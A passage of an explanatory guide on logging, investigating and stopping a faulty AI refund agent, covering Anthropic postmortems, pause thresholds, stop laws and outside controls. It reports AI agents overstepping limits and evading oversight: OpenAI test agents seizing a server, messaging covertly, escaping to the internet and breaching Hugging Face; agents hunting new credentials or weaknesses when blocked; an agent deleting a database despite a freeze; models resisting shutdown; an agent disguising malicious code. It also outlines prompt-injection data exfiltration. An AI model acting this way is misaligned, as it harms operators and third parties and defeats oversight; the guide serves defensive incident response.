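| Question | Record | Who writes it | Could the refund agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it doing now? | Tool calls at the gateway | Gateway server | No, if it has no account there, but it composes the text inside each request |
| Is that normal? | Usual payouts and approval rate by hour | Monitoring software, from the ledger and the claims system | No, if the baseline period is fixed |
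| What has it done? | Ledger of payouts | Payment company | Only by causing more payouts |
| What has it done? | Audit log of the orders database | Database | Only if its credential has administrator rights |
| On whose authority? | Log of credential use | Payment company | No, but anyone who steals the key appears under the agent's name |
| What changed? | Versions of model, instructions, policy, settings and harness | Release system and document store | Yes, if it can edit the policy folder |
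| What is still pending? | Payout queue; second agent's job list | Queue software; second agent's harness | It can add payouts, so the operator should save a dated copy |

The answers in the last column depend on permissions that may be too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one. Turner reports that the NCSC also wants logs that cannot be changed once written, where possible.

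### Building a timeline

No single record covers the whole path from a claim to a payment, so the operator has to join at least two. She can do this reliably if they share an identifier. In the refund workflow, the gateway could assign a reference to each payout request, and the payment company could copy that reference into its ledger. Here are four invented rows from one night:

| Payout reference | Request at the gateway | Payment in the ledger | Credential in the ledger |
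|---|---|---|---|
| R-2041 | 00:51:10 | 01:19:12 | Queue |
| R-2042 | 00:52:26 | 01:20:27 | Queue |
| R-2042 | None | 01:24:40 | Second agent |
| R-2043 | 00:53:41 | None | None |

The top two rows show that the clocks differ. The queue holds payouts for 30 minutes, but the ledger shows the money leaving about 28 minutes after the request. If the queue released the payouts on time, the payment company's clock is about two minutes behind the gateway's.

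R-2042 then appears a second time, with the second agent's credential and no new request at the gateway. The second agent may have tried again after receiving a false report that the payment had failed. The payout for R-2043 is missing, although it should have left by 01:22 on the ledger's clock. It may still be in the queue, or it may have failed, in which case the second agent could be about to retry it.

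This timeline needed no input from either agent, but small gaps in the records would have made it unreliable. Without a shared reference, the operator would have to match payments by amount and time, and several customers might have returned the same $60 item. The workflow makes a payout every 72 seconds on average, so an uncorrected two-minute difference between clocks could pair a payment with the wrong claim. If the two agents shared a credential, the duplicate payment would look as if the queue had released it twice, and she might spend an hour examining the queue.

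Some organisations save money by keeping only a sample of their log entries. If the gateway kept one request in ten, an average of 36 out of 40 suspect payouts would have no matching request, and the operator couldn't tell them from payouts that had bypassed the gateway. Short retention can also remove the record of the cause. If somebody edited the policy three weeks ago and the logs go back only two weeks, they won't show the edit.

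The records of agents and their tools often lack a shared identifier. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from a database company, describes this problem for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for linking models to other software. The agent and the tool each produce a separate trace (a linked record of the steps in a task), and nothing connects the two. If both sides pass on the same trace identifier, logging software can place the tool's record directly under the request that caused it. Both sides must support this feature, so the retailer should check it with a real refund.

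### Two diagnoses at Anthropic

Even the company that runs a model can struggle to find out what changed. Two Anthropic reviews each trace complaints to three overlapping faults or changes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers worse answers that some Claude users received in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers complaints about the company's coding tool in March and April 2026.

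| Began | What changed | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Fix began 4 September; rollout finished 18 September |
| 25 August 2025 | Misconfigured servers occasionally inserted out-of-place characters, such as Thai in English answers | 2 September |
| Late August 2025 | New code for choosing words exposed a bug in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |
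| 4 March 2026 | The coding tool's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's break | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of the model's text | 20 April |

In 2025 the first fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among servers accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. Two days later, in the worst hour, the share reached 16%. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

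Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also restricted when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so they couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the company had no clear way to connect them with recent changes, and nobody immediately suspected the change in traffic. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because its behaviour could depend on whether debugging tools were running.

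On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's public status page, announced that the company had identified the root causes. A customer who relied on the vendor's notices to learn what had changed would have waited that long.

In 2026 the main obstacle was that staff were using a slightly different product from customers. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the complaints at first. The bug that discarded reasoning was harder to reproduce because of an experiment that ran only inside the company. A separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

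The company had promised more sensitive evaluations less than six months before the new complaints began, so it is disappointing that its tests missed the problem again. But this time it could rule out its servers immediately, possibly because of the earlier improvements. It now plans to have more staff use the exact public version, test every change to the tool's standing instructions, and release risky changes gradually. According to both reviews, users' specific examples helped engineers find the faults.

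These are Anthropic's own accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that some users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, and quotes one who still doubted after the review that the company had dealt with everything.

The two cases also differ in what a customer could have detected. All three changes in 2026 affected what the coding tool sent to the model: a lower effort setting, an option that discarded earlier reasoning, and an extra instruction. A customer whose gateway stored complete requests could, in principle, have seen the differences by comparing new requests with older ones. The faults of 2025 arose inside Anthropic's systems after requests arrived, so the customer's records of model, instructions and settings would probably have looked the same throughout.

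To detect that second kind of change, the retailer could run a fixed set of test claims every day and compare the decisions with known correct answers. This would catch large faults more reliably than small ones. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests independently, 100 test claims have only a 55% chance of including an affected request (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), and the agent might still decide that claim correctly. If the fault affects 16% of requests, the test would almost certainly include several affected ones. Complaints may reveal a small fault sooner. Customer service should therefore record each complaint with its time and claim reference, and the operator should be able to add complaints to the timeline.

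### Summaries and reasoning written by the model

An operator under pressure will probably look at a dashboard before opening any log. Suppose it shows "1,200 payouts today" and "99% within policy". Software counted the payouts in the payment company's ledger, so the first figure is independent of the refund agent. The second comes from labels the agent attached to claims when approving them, so it reflects only the agent's assessment of its own decisions.

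The same goes for a "System status" summary if the suspect model wrote it, even from the correct logs. A second model may repeat the first one's labels, so the dashboard should show the source of each figure. To measure compliance with policy, the retailer could have staff regularly read a random sample of approved claims and show the result in place of the agent's label.

Stored reasoning text also needs a label, such as "written by the suspect model before the action; unverified". The label should include the time, session and model version, and whether the text is complete or a summary.

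The log should record what the model wrote separately from what the harness later sent back to it. When reasoning was discarded at Anthropic, the coding tool kept working while it lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. An investigator with a full log of such a session could have read reasons that were no longer in the model's input.

### Standards, legal duties and privacy

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for records of software activity, is developing a format for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name, version and identifier, the conversation, and the data source. It also has separate fields for the model the workflow requested and the model that answered, so operators can detect a vendor's update if the new version has a new name.

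The format was still under development in May 2026, according to Greptime, and field names could change. Its fields for an agent's run don't include the credential used or the version of a policy document, so the retailer would have to add both. A company can reasonably adopt the format now, but the operator won't be able to answer all five questions with the format alone.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 will require the companies that provide or use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

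These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law covers. A shop's refund agent probably falls outside those categories, but keeping its basic logs for at least six months is still sensible.

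Keeping everything for that long would create a privacy problem. Refund claims contain names and addresses, and a customer may mention an illness to explain a return. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages to and from a model are likely to contain personal information, and its format leaves them out by default. If the organisation hasn't chosen to record them before an incident, the operator will know that the agent handled claim R-2042 at 00:52, but not what the customer wrote or which policy the agent read.

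A practical compromise is to store the contents separately and put only a reference in the log entry. Greptime reports that the format's designers recommend this for systems that handle sensitive data, because the separate store can have its own access rules and retention period. The retailer could keep references, times, amounts and versions for six months, and the text of claims for perhaps 60 days. The person on call could open that text in an emergency, and the system would record each access. Nobody could reread the claims behind a fault discovered after 90 days, but this arrangement avoids the more common mistake of keeping sensitive text for months while the person who needs it at night has no permission to read it.

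### A test for the person on call

Two people need to test the records. One is an engineer, who should use the refund agent's own credentials during working hours to try to change or delete a test entry in each log. Every attempt should fail.

The person on call should then go through the list below alone, at night, with her ordinary account and from wherever she would normally answer an alarm. The refund workflow can keep running, but she may not ask the agents anything or use any AI assistant, search tool or summary. She notes how long each item takes and what gets in the way, such as an expired password or a login code that goes to a colleague's phone. The workflow pays out $500 every ten minutes, so the items at the top matter most.

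1. Open the payment company's ledger and list the refunds from the past hour.
2. Count the payouts in the queue, add up their value, and find out when the next one leaves.
3. List the second agent's unfinished jobs, including retries.
4. Find the latest tool call by each agent in the gateway log.
5. Choose a refund in the ledger and find its request at the gateway by reference alone.
6. Work out the difference between the two clocks.
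7. Identify the credential that paid the refund and the agent or person it belongs to.
8. Find the entry for the same refund in the audit log of the orders database.
9. Open the customer's claim and the policy text that the harness supplied with it.
10. List the past month's changes to the model, instructions, policy, settings and harness, with the person responsible for each.
11. Look up the normal number of payouts and the normal approval rate for this hour of the week.
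12. Find the oldest entry in each log, and check that it predates the oldest change on the list.

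## Deciding when to intervene, and who decides

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems while looking for solutions to their test tasks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

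OpenAI's staff had faced three decisions about these tests in the two weeks before the break-in. The first came on 27 June, when a security monitor detected a scan of the research network for open connections. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that agents were leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and were using the server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

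Late on 4 July the server failed under the volume of agent activity. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different weakness.

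| Decision | What responders knew | What investigators established later |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: let the test continue | Agents were scanning the network, exchanging messages and using a shared server as a stepping stone | Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before |
| 5 July: take the server offline | Agents had administrator control | They had held it for nine days |
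| 7 July: resume cyber tests | Staff had closed the weakness they knew about | Another weakness remained |

Judging these decisions fairly means ignoring the right-hand column. On 27 June nobody could foresee a break-in at another company, and scanning is roughly what one would expect during a hacking test. Using the server as a stepping stone was harder to explain away, because the server was there to supply software. But OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call advice and doesn't say how many similar alerts the staff had seen, so an outsider can't tell how alarming this one should have looked. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is also unclear how much stopping the test would have achieved. If staff had stopped it on 27 June and restarted it the next morning on the same server, probably little would have changed.

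The restart on 7 July is easier to criticise given what people knew at the time. They knew that agents had found and used a weakness that the server's developer hadn't known about. Fixing it closed one route, but the tests still gave agents a reason to look for others. It was reasonable to expect them to do so, even though nobody could have known which weakness would come next and the leaders responsible for the response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

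### The burden of proof

After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule for severe alerts, such as one reporting that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Under the new rule, staff pause unless they can rule out a real problem. On 27 June they asked instead whether the evidence required a stop, which favoured carrying on when they were unsure. The new default lets a tired responder with an incomplete picture pause the work without first having to persuade the team doing it.

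Responders could still disagree about what "false" means in the rule. The scan on 27 June was real, but a responder might have called the alert false because hacking tests involve scanning. OpenAI is therefore drafting a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under that list, the messages alone would probably have required escalation.

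OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, so an activity could run for an hour before anyone pauses it. The company estimates, in retrospect, that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier page helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach but did not prevent it.

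### When a pause is worth its cost

A pause is a restriction or stop that the operator expects to reverse soon. Let C be the cost of pausing, L the loss that the pause would avoid if the fault is real, and p the probability that it is real. Pausing costs C in either case. Carrying on costs p × L on average. Pausing is therefore cheaper when p × L > C, which gives the threshold

p > C / L.

Suppose that pausing the refund workflow overnight costs $500 in staff time and apologies, and that a real fault would lose $20,000 over the same eight hours. Both figures are invented. The threshold is 500 / 20,000, or 2.5%.

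| Probability that the fault is real | Average cost of carrying on | Cost of pausing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | $500 | Carry on |
| 2.5% | $500 | $500 | Either |
| 10% | $2,000 | $500 | Pause |
| 50% | $10,000 | $500 | Pause |

An operator who thinks the alarm is 90% likely to be false should still pause. She doesn't need a precise estimate, because she can ask whether she would bet 39 to 1 that nothing is wrong.

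L includes only losses that the pause can still prevent, so refunds already sent don't count. If the damage is complete, a pause may achieve nothing. An average is a poor guide when a loss could bankrupt the company, and that risk would justify a lower threshold.

The same reasoning applies to spending half an hour investigating first. If both costs build up evenly over the eight hours, a 30-minute pause costs about $31 and 30 minutes of a real fault costs $1,250. The ratio is still 2.5%, so if the probability of a real fault is higher than that, she should pause first and investigate afterwards.

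Waiting makes more sense if most of the $500 falls due as soon as she pauses, perhaps because she has to call in colleagues. Suppose a half-hour check would show whether the fault is real. If she waits for it, she pays $1,250 plus $500 when the fault is real and nothing when it isn't. Waiting is then cheaper on average than pausing immediately if the probability of a real fault is below about 29%. A half-hour wait is therefore easier to justify for a computing job that is expensive to interrupt than for a payout queue that staff can hold and release in a minute.

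### False alarms and critical services

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how often real faults occur, as well as on the quality of the alarm. Suppose the refund workflow develops a serious fault on one night in 200. The alarm sounds on 90% of those nights and on 5% of healthy ones. The probability of a fault, given an alarm, is then

(0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 8.3%.

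About 11 in 12 alarms are false, but pausing for every one is still right. The retailer would have about 20 alarms a year, and pausing for them would cost $10,000 and avoid about $33,000 in losses. If the alarm sounded on 20% of healthy nights instead, there would be about 74 alarms a year and only 2.2% would be real, just below the threshold for pausing.

These calculations leave out alarm fatigue, the effect where people may start to dismiss alarms after seeing many of them. If each needless pause makes staff one percentage point more likely to ignore the next real fault, every false alarm costs an extra $200 (1% of $20,000), and the threshold rises to about 3.5%.

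A quick second check can help more than a higher threshold. In the 8.3% case, the operator might look in the payment company's ledger for payouts with no matching request. Suppose she would find these in 80% of real faults and 10% of false alarms, perhaps because of delayed records. If she finds any, the probability of a real fault rises to 42%, and she should pause the workflow. If she doesn't, it falls to about 2%, and she can keep the workflow running and check again soon.

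Some services are dangerous to interrupt. If pausing an AI workflow that assigns ambulances would do three quarters as much harm as the suspected fault, a responder should be at least 75% confident that the fault is real before pausing it. A responder who followed the refund rule there could hurt people over a false alarm. Waiting for near-certainty is also a bad plan, so the organisation should look for a less disruptive override, such as letting the AI recommend an ambulance while a dispatcher confirms it. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure, as Perez notes.

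The retailer should work out its thresholds before an incident and turn them into triggers that the person on call can check against the records, such as an approval rate above 85% for 15 minutes or a payout with no matching request. "A serious breach of customers' rights" would be a poor trigger. *When Should an AI Incident Trigger an International Response* warns that thresholds tied closely to legal definitions may be impractical to apply under time pressure.

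### Human and automatic stops

An automatic stop can act within seconds, without a person's reluctance to annoy a director, but it may miss context that a person would recognise, such as a product recall that explains an odd run of refunds. Which to use depends on how fast the damage grows, how clear the trigger is, and how much harm a mistaken stop would do.

OpenAI is building a combination of the two. People decide first, but if nobody answers a page within a short period, software will terminate the test. Under most arrangements, the activity would continue if nobody answered. OpenAI's system is narrower than the fully autonomous shutdown it has said it wants for severe cases.

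*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a more ambitious system, in which the agent handles its own incidents. After the agent uses a tool, the system selects the relevant rules and prompts the agent to check whether an incident they describe has occurred, such as the agent copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the agent judges that one has, it follows written instructions to contain and repair the damage, then ends the task. It also writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

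The researchers tried this with GPT-5 running three types of agent and judged the outcomes by hand:

| Agent | Incidents detected | Average time to check | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 542 of 567 | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Acts in a simulated household | 143 of 143 | 9 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Uses a web browser | 44 of 47 | 12 seconds | 26 seconds |

No human on-call team could match these times. The system also raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, 50 in the household and 35 in the browser. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would have about a 43% chance of raising none in 85 tasks, yet it would average 12 a day in a workflow making 1,200 daily payouts. The browser agent also completed only eight of its 35 safe tasks, so many of those runs weren't examples of normal work.

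A bigger limitation is that the check happens after the action. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, the researchers treated the damage as irreversible and didn't score repair. The system might have detected the deletion of PocketOS's database, but only after it happened.

The agent also judges whether it has caused an incident, which brings back the problem of self-diagnosis. A fault that corrupts the agent's material could also corrupt its judgement. Detection worked well here for risks the researchers had described in advance. When GPT-5 wrote the rules without human correction, detection fell to between 85% and 96%, depending on the agent, and some of GPT-5's repair instructions were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

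Xiao and colleagues suggest sending cases to a person when the agent reports low confidence. That would help only if the agent's confidence tracked its accuracy, but in Ferrara's study of self-reports, confidence predicted accuracy no better than chance for six of the eight models. The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

A retailer can get most of the speed without relying on the agent, by having ordinary software read the payment company's ledger and hold the queue when payouts exceed a fixed number. The first automatic action should be narrow and easy to reverse, because it will sometimes be wrong. If the approval rate looks odd, the software can reasonably hold payouts for 20 minutes while a person checks. It should usually shut down the whole refund service only if nobody responds.

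### Who may restrict, stop and restart

In some industries, any employee may stop work that seems unsafe. The same rule makes sense for AI workflows because the first person to notice a fault is often not the most senior, and finding a manager takes time. But people who are allowed to intervene don't always do so. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than 20 minutes, people passed him without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later.

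The 27 June decision raises a different problem. The on-call staff *advised* that a stop wasn't required, and OpenAI doesn't say who, if anyone, then decided to continue. The company now plans to specify who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a return to service. For the refund workflow, a workable division might be:

| Decision | Who may take it | Condition |
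|---|---|---|
| Restrict the workflow | Person on call, alone | A listed trigger, or her own concern |
| Stop the workflow | Person on call, alone | A restriction isn't enough, or she can't tell; she informs the duty manager afterwards |
| Keep running after a severe alarm | Duty manager | A written reason within 30 minutes |
| Restart | Duty manager and an engineer together | Evidence that doesn't depend on the agent |

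Emergency plans often omit the third row, so the workflow continues by default if nobody decides. Requiring a name and a reason makes continuing a deliberate decision. It also gives reviewers a record of what the manager knew at the time, which is the best protection against hindsight bias.

Restarting a workflow should require approval from more people than stopping it. A needless stop usually does known and limited harm, while a mistaken restart exposes the organisation to the original fault again. The manager responsible for clearing refunds quickly shouldn't approve a restart alone, because she has an incentive to believe the fault is fixed.

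The operator's authority inside her own company may not be enough to stop a workflow. If she needs the payment company to block a credential, that company must already recognise her as someone who can request it. Otherwise she may spend hours trying to prove who she is.

The organisation also has to protect people whose stops prove needless. With the alarm described earlier, 11 of every 12 correct pauses would prove needless, so a manager who criticised the operator for each one would teach her to ignore alarms. The organisation can promise in a written policy that it won't penalise anyone for a stop made in good faith, whatever the investigation finds. The retailer should charge the $500 to a central budget so that the operator's team doesn't pay for her caution. Reviews should cover decisions to continue as well as decisions to stop, or staff will soon notice that only stops are questioned.

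### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez found that about 80% of the AI incidents he analysed involved no stop. It would be easy to read this as saying that 80% had no *usable* stop, but his figures show something else:

| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something or someone stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was technically possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
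| A stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built the technology | 126 | 10% |

By this count, 52% of the incidents had no usable stop. In another 28%, somebody could have acted and didn't.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 entries to develop his questions, then had two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, classify the other 1,400 independently. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale that corrects for agreement by chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. Perez resolved disagreements under rules he had fixed in advance. He also reviewed 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed,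 and changed the classification of five.

The 80% figure is therefore more reliable than the breakdown beneath it, but it doesn't measure how often operators fail when they have a chance to intervene. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete, so a fatal car crash that was over in seconds appears as an incident without a stop. And when an operator stops a fault before it hurts anyone, the incident may never reach the database.

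Most of the incidents are also very different from a refund workflow. Only 120 involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, and many of those were vehicles or robots. The share that lacked legal authority is large partly because harms from AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, were classified as legal gaps. Among the more autonomous systems for which a stop was possible but missing, 30 of 35 lacked the technology. A retailer already has the authority to stop its own agent, so the useful warnings for it are the missing technology and the 340 cases in which nobody used an available stop.

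### What the law requires

The best-known legal requirement for a stop is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to let human overseers halt them in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Under Article 26, an organisation using such a system must suspend its use when it has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the Act's logging duties, these provisions won't apply before December 2027. They also leave the organisation to decide what evidence is enough and who makes the decision. Perez points out that no public authority can use the Article 14 stop, although the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

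EU rules on algorithmic trading are more specific. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to have "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm's compliance staff must have access to this function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. For a refund workflow, the equivalent would be a control that empties the payout queue and a person outside the refund team who can always access it. Retailers are not required to provide either, but both cost little.

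Binding requirements on stopping AI are still rare. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found them in only seven. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most fully. After a serious incident, developers and providers must act to fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension.

In early October 2026, the US AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act if, for example, its system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or hid its actions from monitoring. Unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, and the company would carry it out. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s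 Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports proposed fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order. Several of these triggers would be hard to establish quickly. A responder can count payouts, but she needs records that the system couldn't alter to show that it hid its actions.

The US government has already caused a shutdown without such a law. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It didn't restore Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July. A retailer whose refund agent ran on Fable 5 could have lost the agent for more than two weeks, without any fault in its own workflow or any say in the decision.

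## Restricting and stopping the workflow

At 1:30 a.m., the person on call at the retailer finds the duplicate payment on R-2042 and decides to intervene. She can choose from at least nine measures. The table lists them roughly in order of how much of the organisation's work they interrupt, starting with the least.

| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | Evidence at risk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
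| Require approval | Payouts that nobody has approved | Both agents and their other actions | Little | Staff time |
| Make access read-only | Changes through the agent's own account | Reading, web requests, the queue, the second agent | Little | Staff enter every decision |
| Disable one tool | Calls to that tool through the gateway | Other tools, other routes to the same system | Old settings, if the change overwrites them | One function |
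| Cap spending or rate | Payouts above the cap | Payouts below it, right or wrong | Little | Some valid refunds wait |
| Hold the queue | Release of waiting payouts | Both agents, payments that bypass the queue | The list of payouts, if someone empties the queue | Late refunds |
| Revoke credentials | New requests with those credentials | The agents, some open sessions, the queue | Account history, if someone deletes the account | Anything that shares the credential |
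| Cut network access | Contact between the agents' machines and other systems | Programs on those machines, a queue hosted elsewhere | Logs that travel over the same connection | Every service on those machines |
| End the processes | The agents on those machines | The queue, copies elsewhere, automatic restarts | Memory and temporary files | Half-finished work |
| Shut down the model service | All new output from the model | The queue and other ordinary software | Unsaved sessions | Every workflow that uses the model |

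A broad measure can save less money than a narrow one. Shutting down the model service would halt every workflow that uses the model, but the 25 payouts in the queue would still go out. Holding the queue would stop those payouts and interrupt almost nothing else.

### Restrictions that leave the agent running

Requiring approval works best at the point where payouts leave the queue, because it also covers payouts the agent queued before anyone noticed the fault. If each check takes three minutes, reviewing 50 payouts an hour takes two and a half people, and a single night worker can clear only 20 an hour. She also needs to see the customer's claim and the policy, because the agent's recommendation alone gives her little basis for overruling it.

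Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, explains that an agent with read-only access to private data can still leak it if the agent also takes in outside content and can send requests to the internet. An instruction hidden in a document can make the agent put private data into a URL and request that page. In the refund workflow, a customer's claim could carry the instruction, and the data could be other customers' addresses. The operator should therefore combine read-only access with a list of approved network destinations.

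Disabling a tool blocks one way to take an action, but a persistent agent may look for another. The PocketOS agent looked for a different token when its credential failed, and OpenAI's agents found a second weakness after staff had fixed the first. If the operator disables the payout tool at the gateway, she still has to block the second agent's direct connection to the payment system.

A cap limits the loss but doesn't separate valid payouts from wrong ones. Suppose a fault has raised payouts from 50 an hour to 68, and the extra 18 are wrong. A cap of 60 blocks eight payouts an hour. If those eight are a typical mixture, about six are valid refunds, and 16 wrong payouts worth nearly $1,000 still go out every hour. A cap is useful as a permanent limit because it stops a runaway loop from emptying the account overnight, but it is a weak response to a fault the operator already knows about.

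Holding the queue preserves the record of which claims were about to be paid, which emptying it could erase. The agent can still add payouts to a held queue. After two hours at the normal rate, the queue would contain 125 payouts worth $7,500, and 100 of them would have passed their 30-minute delay. If somebody lifted the hold without reviewing them, the software might release all 100 at once.

### Cutting off the agent's access

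When the operator revokes a credential, other systems refuse new requests that use it, but the agent keeps running, and a session it opened earlier may stay valid until it expires. Turner reports that Britain's NCSC counts authenticated sessions among an agent's credentials, along with access keys and grants of access to other services. The operator therefore needs to revoke all of these. She should suspend the agent's account instead of deleting it, because deletion may remove its history. If the second agent shared a credential with the retailer's shop tills, revoking that credential would also stop refunds in the shops.

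Cutting network access separates an agent from its tools and, if the model runs elsewhere, from the model too. The machine's memory stays intact for investigators. The operator can also reduce access in stages, and Heaton lists the four levels that the NCSC uses:

1. unrestricted internet access;
2. a list of approved destinations;
3. access to the model's own service and nothing else;
4. no outside access, with the model running inside the closed environment.

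If the operator allowed connections only to the model's service, the refund agent could still produce text but could not reach the payment company. She should also keep open the connection that carries logs off the machine, or the record will end when she most needs it.

Hugging Face had to rely on this kind of measure in July 2026 because the agents attacking it ran on OpenAI's machines and it could not shut them down. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. By then the agents had taken roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days. Hugging Face had protected itself, but agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

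Ending a process loses whatever it kept only in memory, such as tool results not yet logged. Many systems run agents in containers, which are isolated software environments, and delete each container when its process ends, so files inside it can be lost too. Software that keeps services running may start a new copy of the agent within seconds, so the operator has to switch off automatic restarts before ending the process.

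A customer usually can't shut down a hosted model, but it can revoke the key it uses to call the vendor. Revoking the key halts every workflow that uses it, unless the harness switches to another vendor's model when a call fails. Switching is useful in an ordinary outage, but during a suspected fault it could result in a second model applying the same faulty policy document.

### Why the control must sit outside the model

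Typing "stop" into the agent's conversation is the easiest thing to try and may well work, but it is only a request. The harness adds the message to the prompt, possibly after the current tool call has finished, and the model generates a reply that takes it into account. That reply can still contain another payout request. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database despite his instruction to freeze the code. In a long session, the instruction may also drop out of the prompt. Turner describes the NCSC's concern that an agent can lose important constraints when software compresses earlier text to save space.

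The request also reaches only part of the workflow. Messages in the conversation don't control the payout queue, and the second agent runs in a separate conversation. If the first agent replies that everything has stopped, its reply is another self-diagnosis that the operator has to check.

In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. An outside control is useful even when an agent complies fully, because the agent may already have passed its work to another agent or process that never receives the instruction to stop.

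An outside control takes effect whatever text the model produces. If the gateway refuses payout requests, none will reach the queue, however many the agent generates. The agent's credentials must not allow it to change the gateway's settings, so the restrictions cannot be kept in a file on a machine where the agent can edit files. Heaton also repeats the NCSC's warning that agents can find weaknesses in the controls placed on them. Using both a hold on the queue and a suspension at the payment company is therefore safer than using either alone, because a single weakness is unlikely to defeat both.

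Asking the agent to stop before closing these controls can make matters worse. In a July 2026 test described in the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A refund agent that learns of its errors could try to help by reversing payments or correcting records, which would confuse the timeline. The operator should send the message only after closing the outside controls, if she sends it at all.

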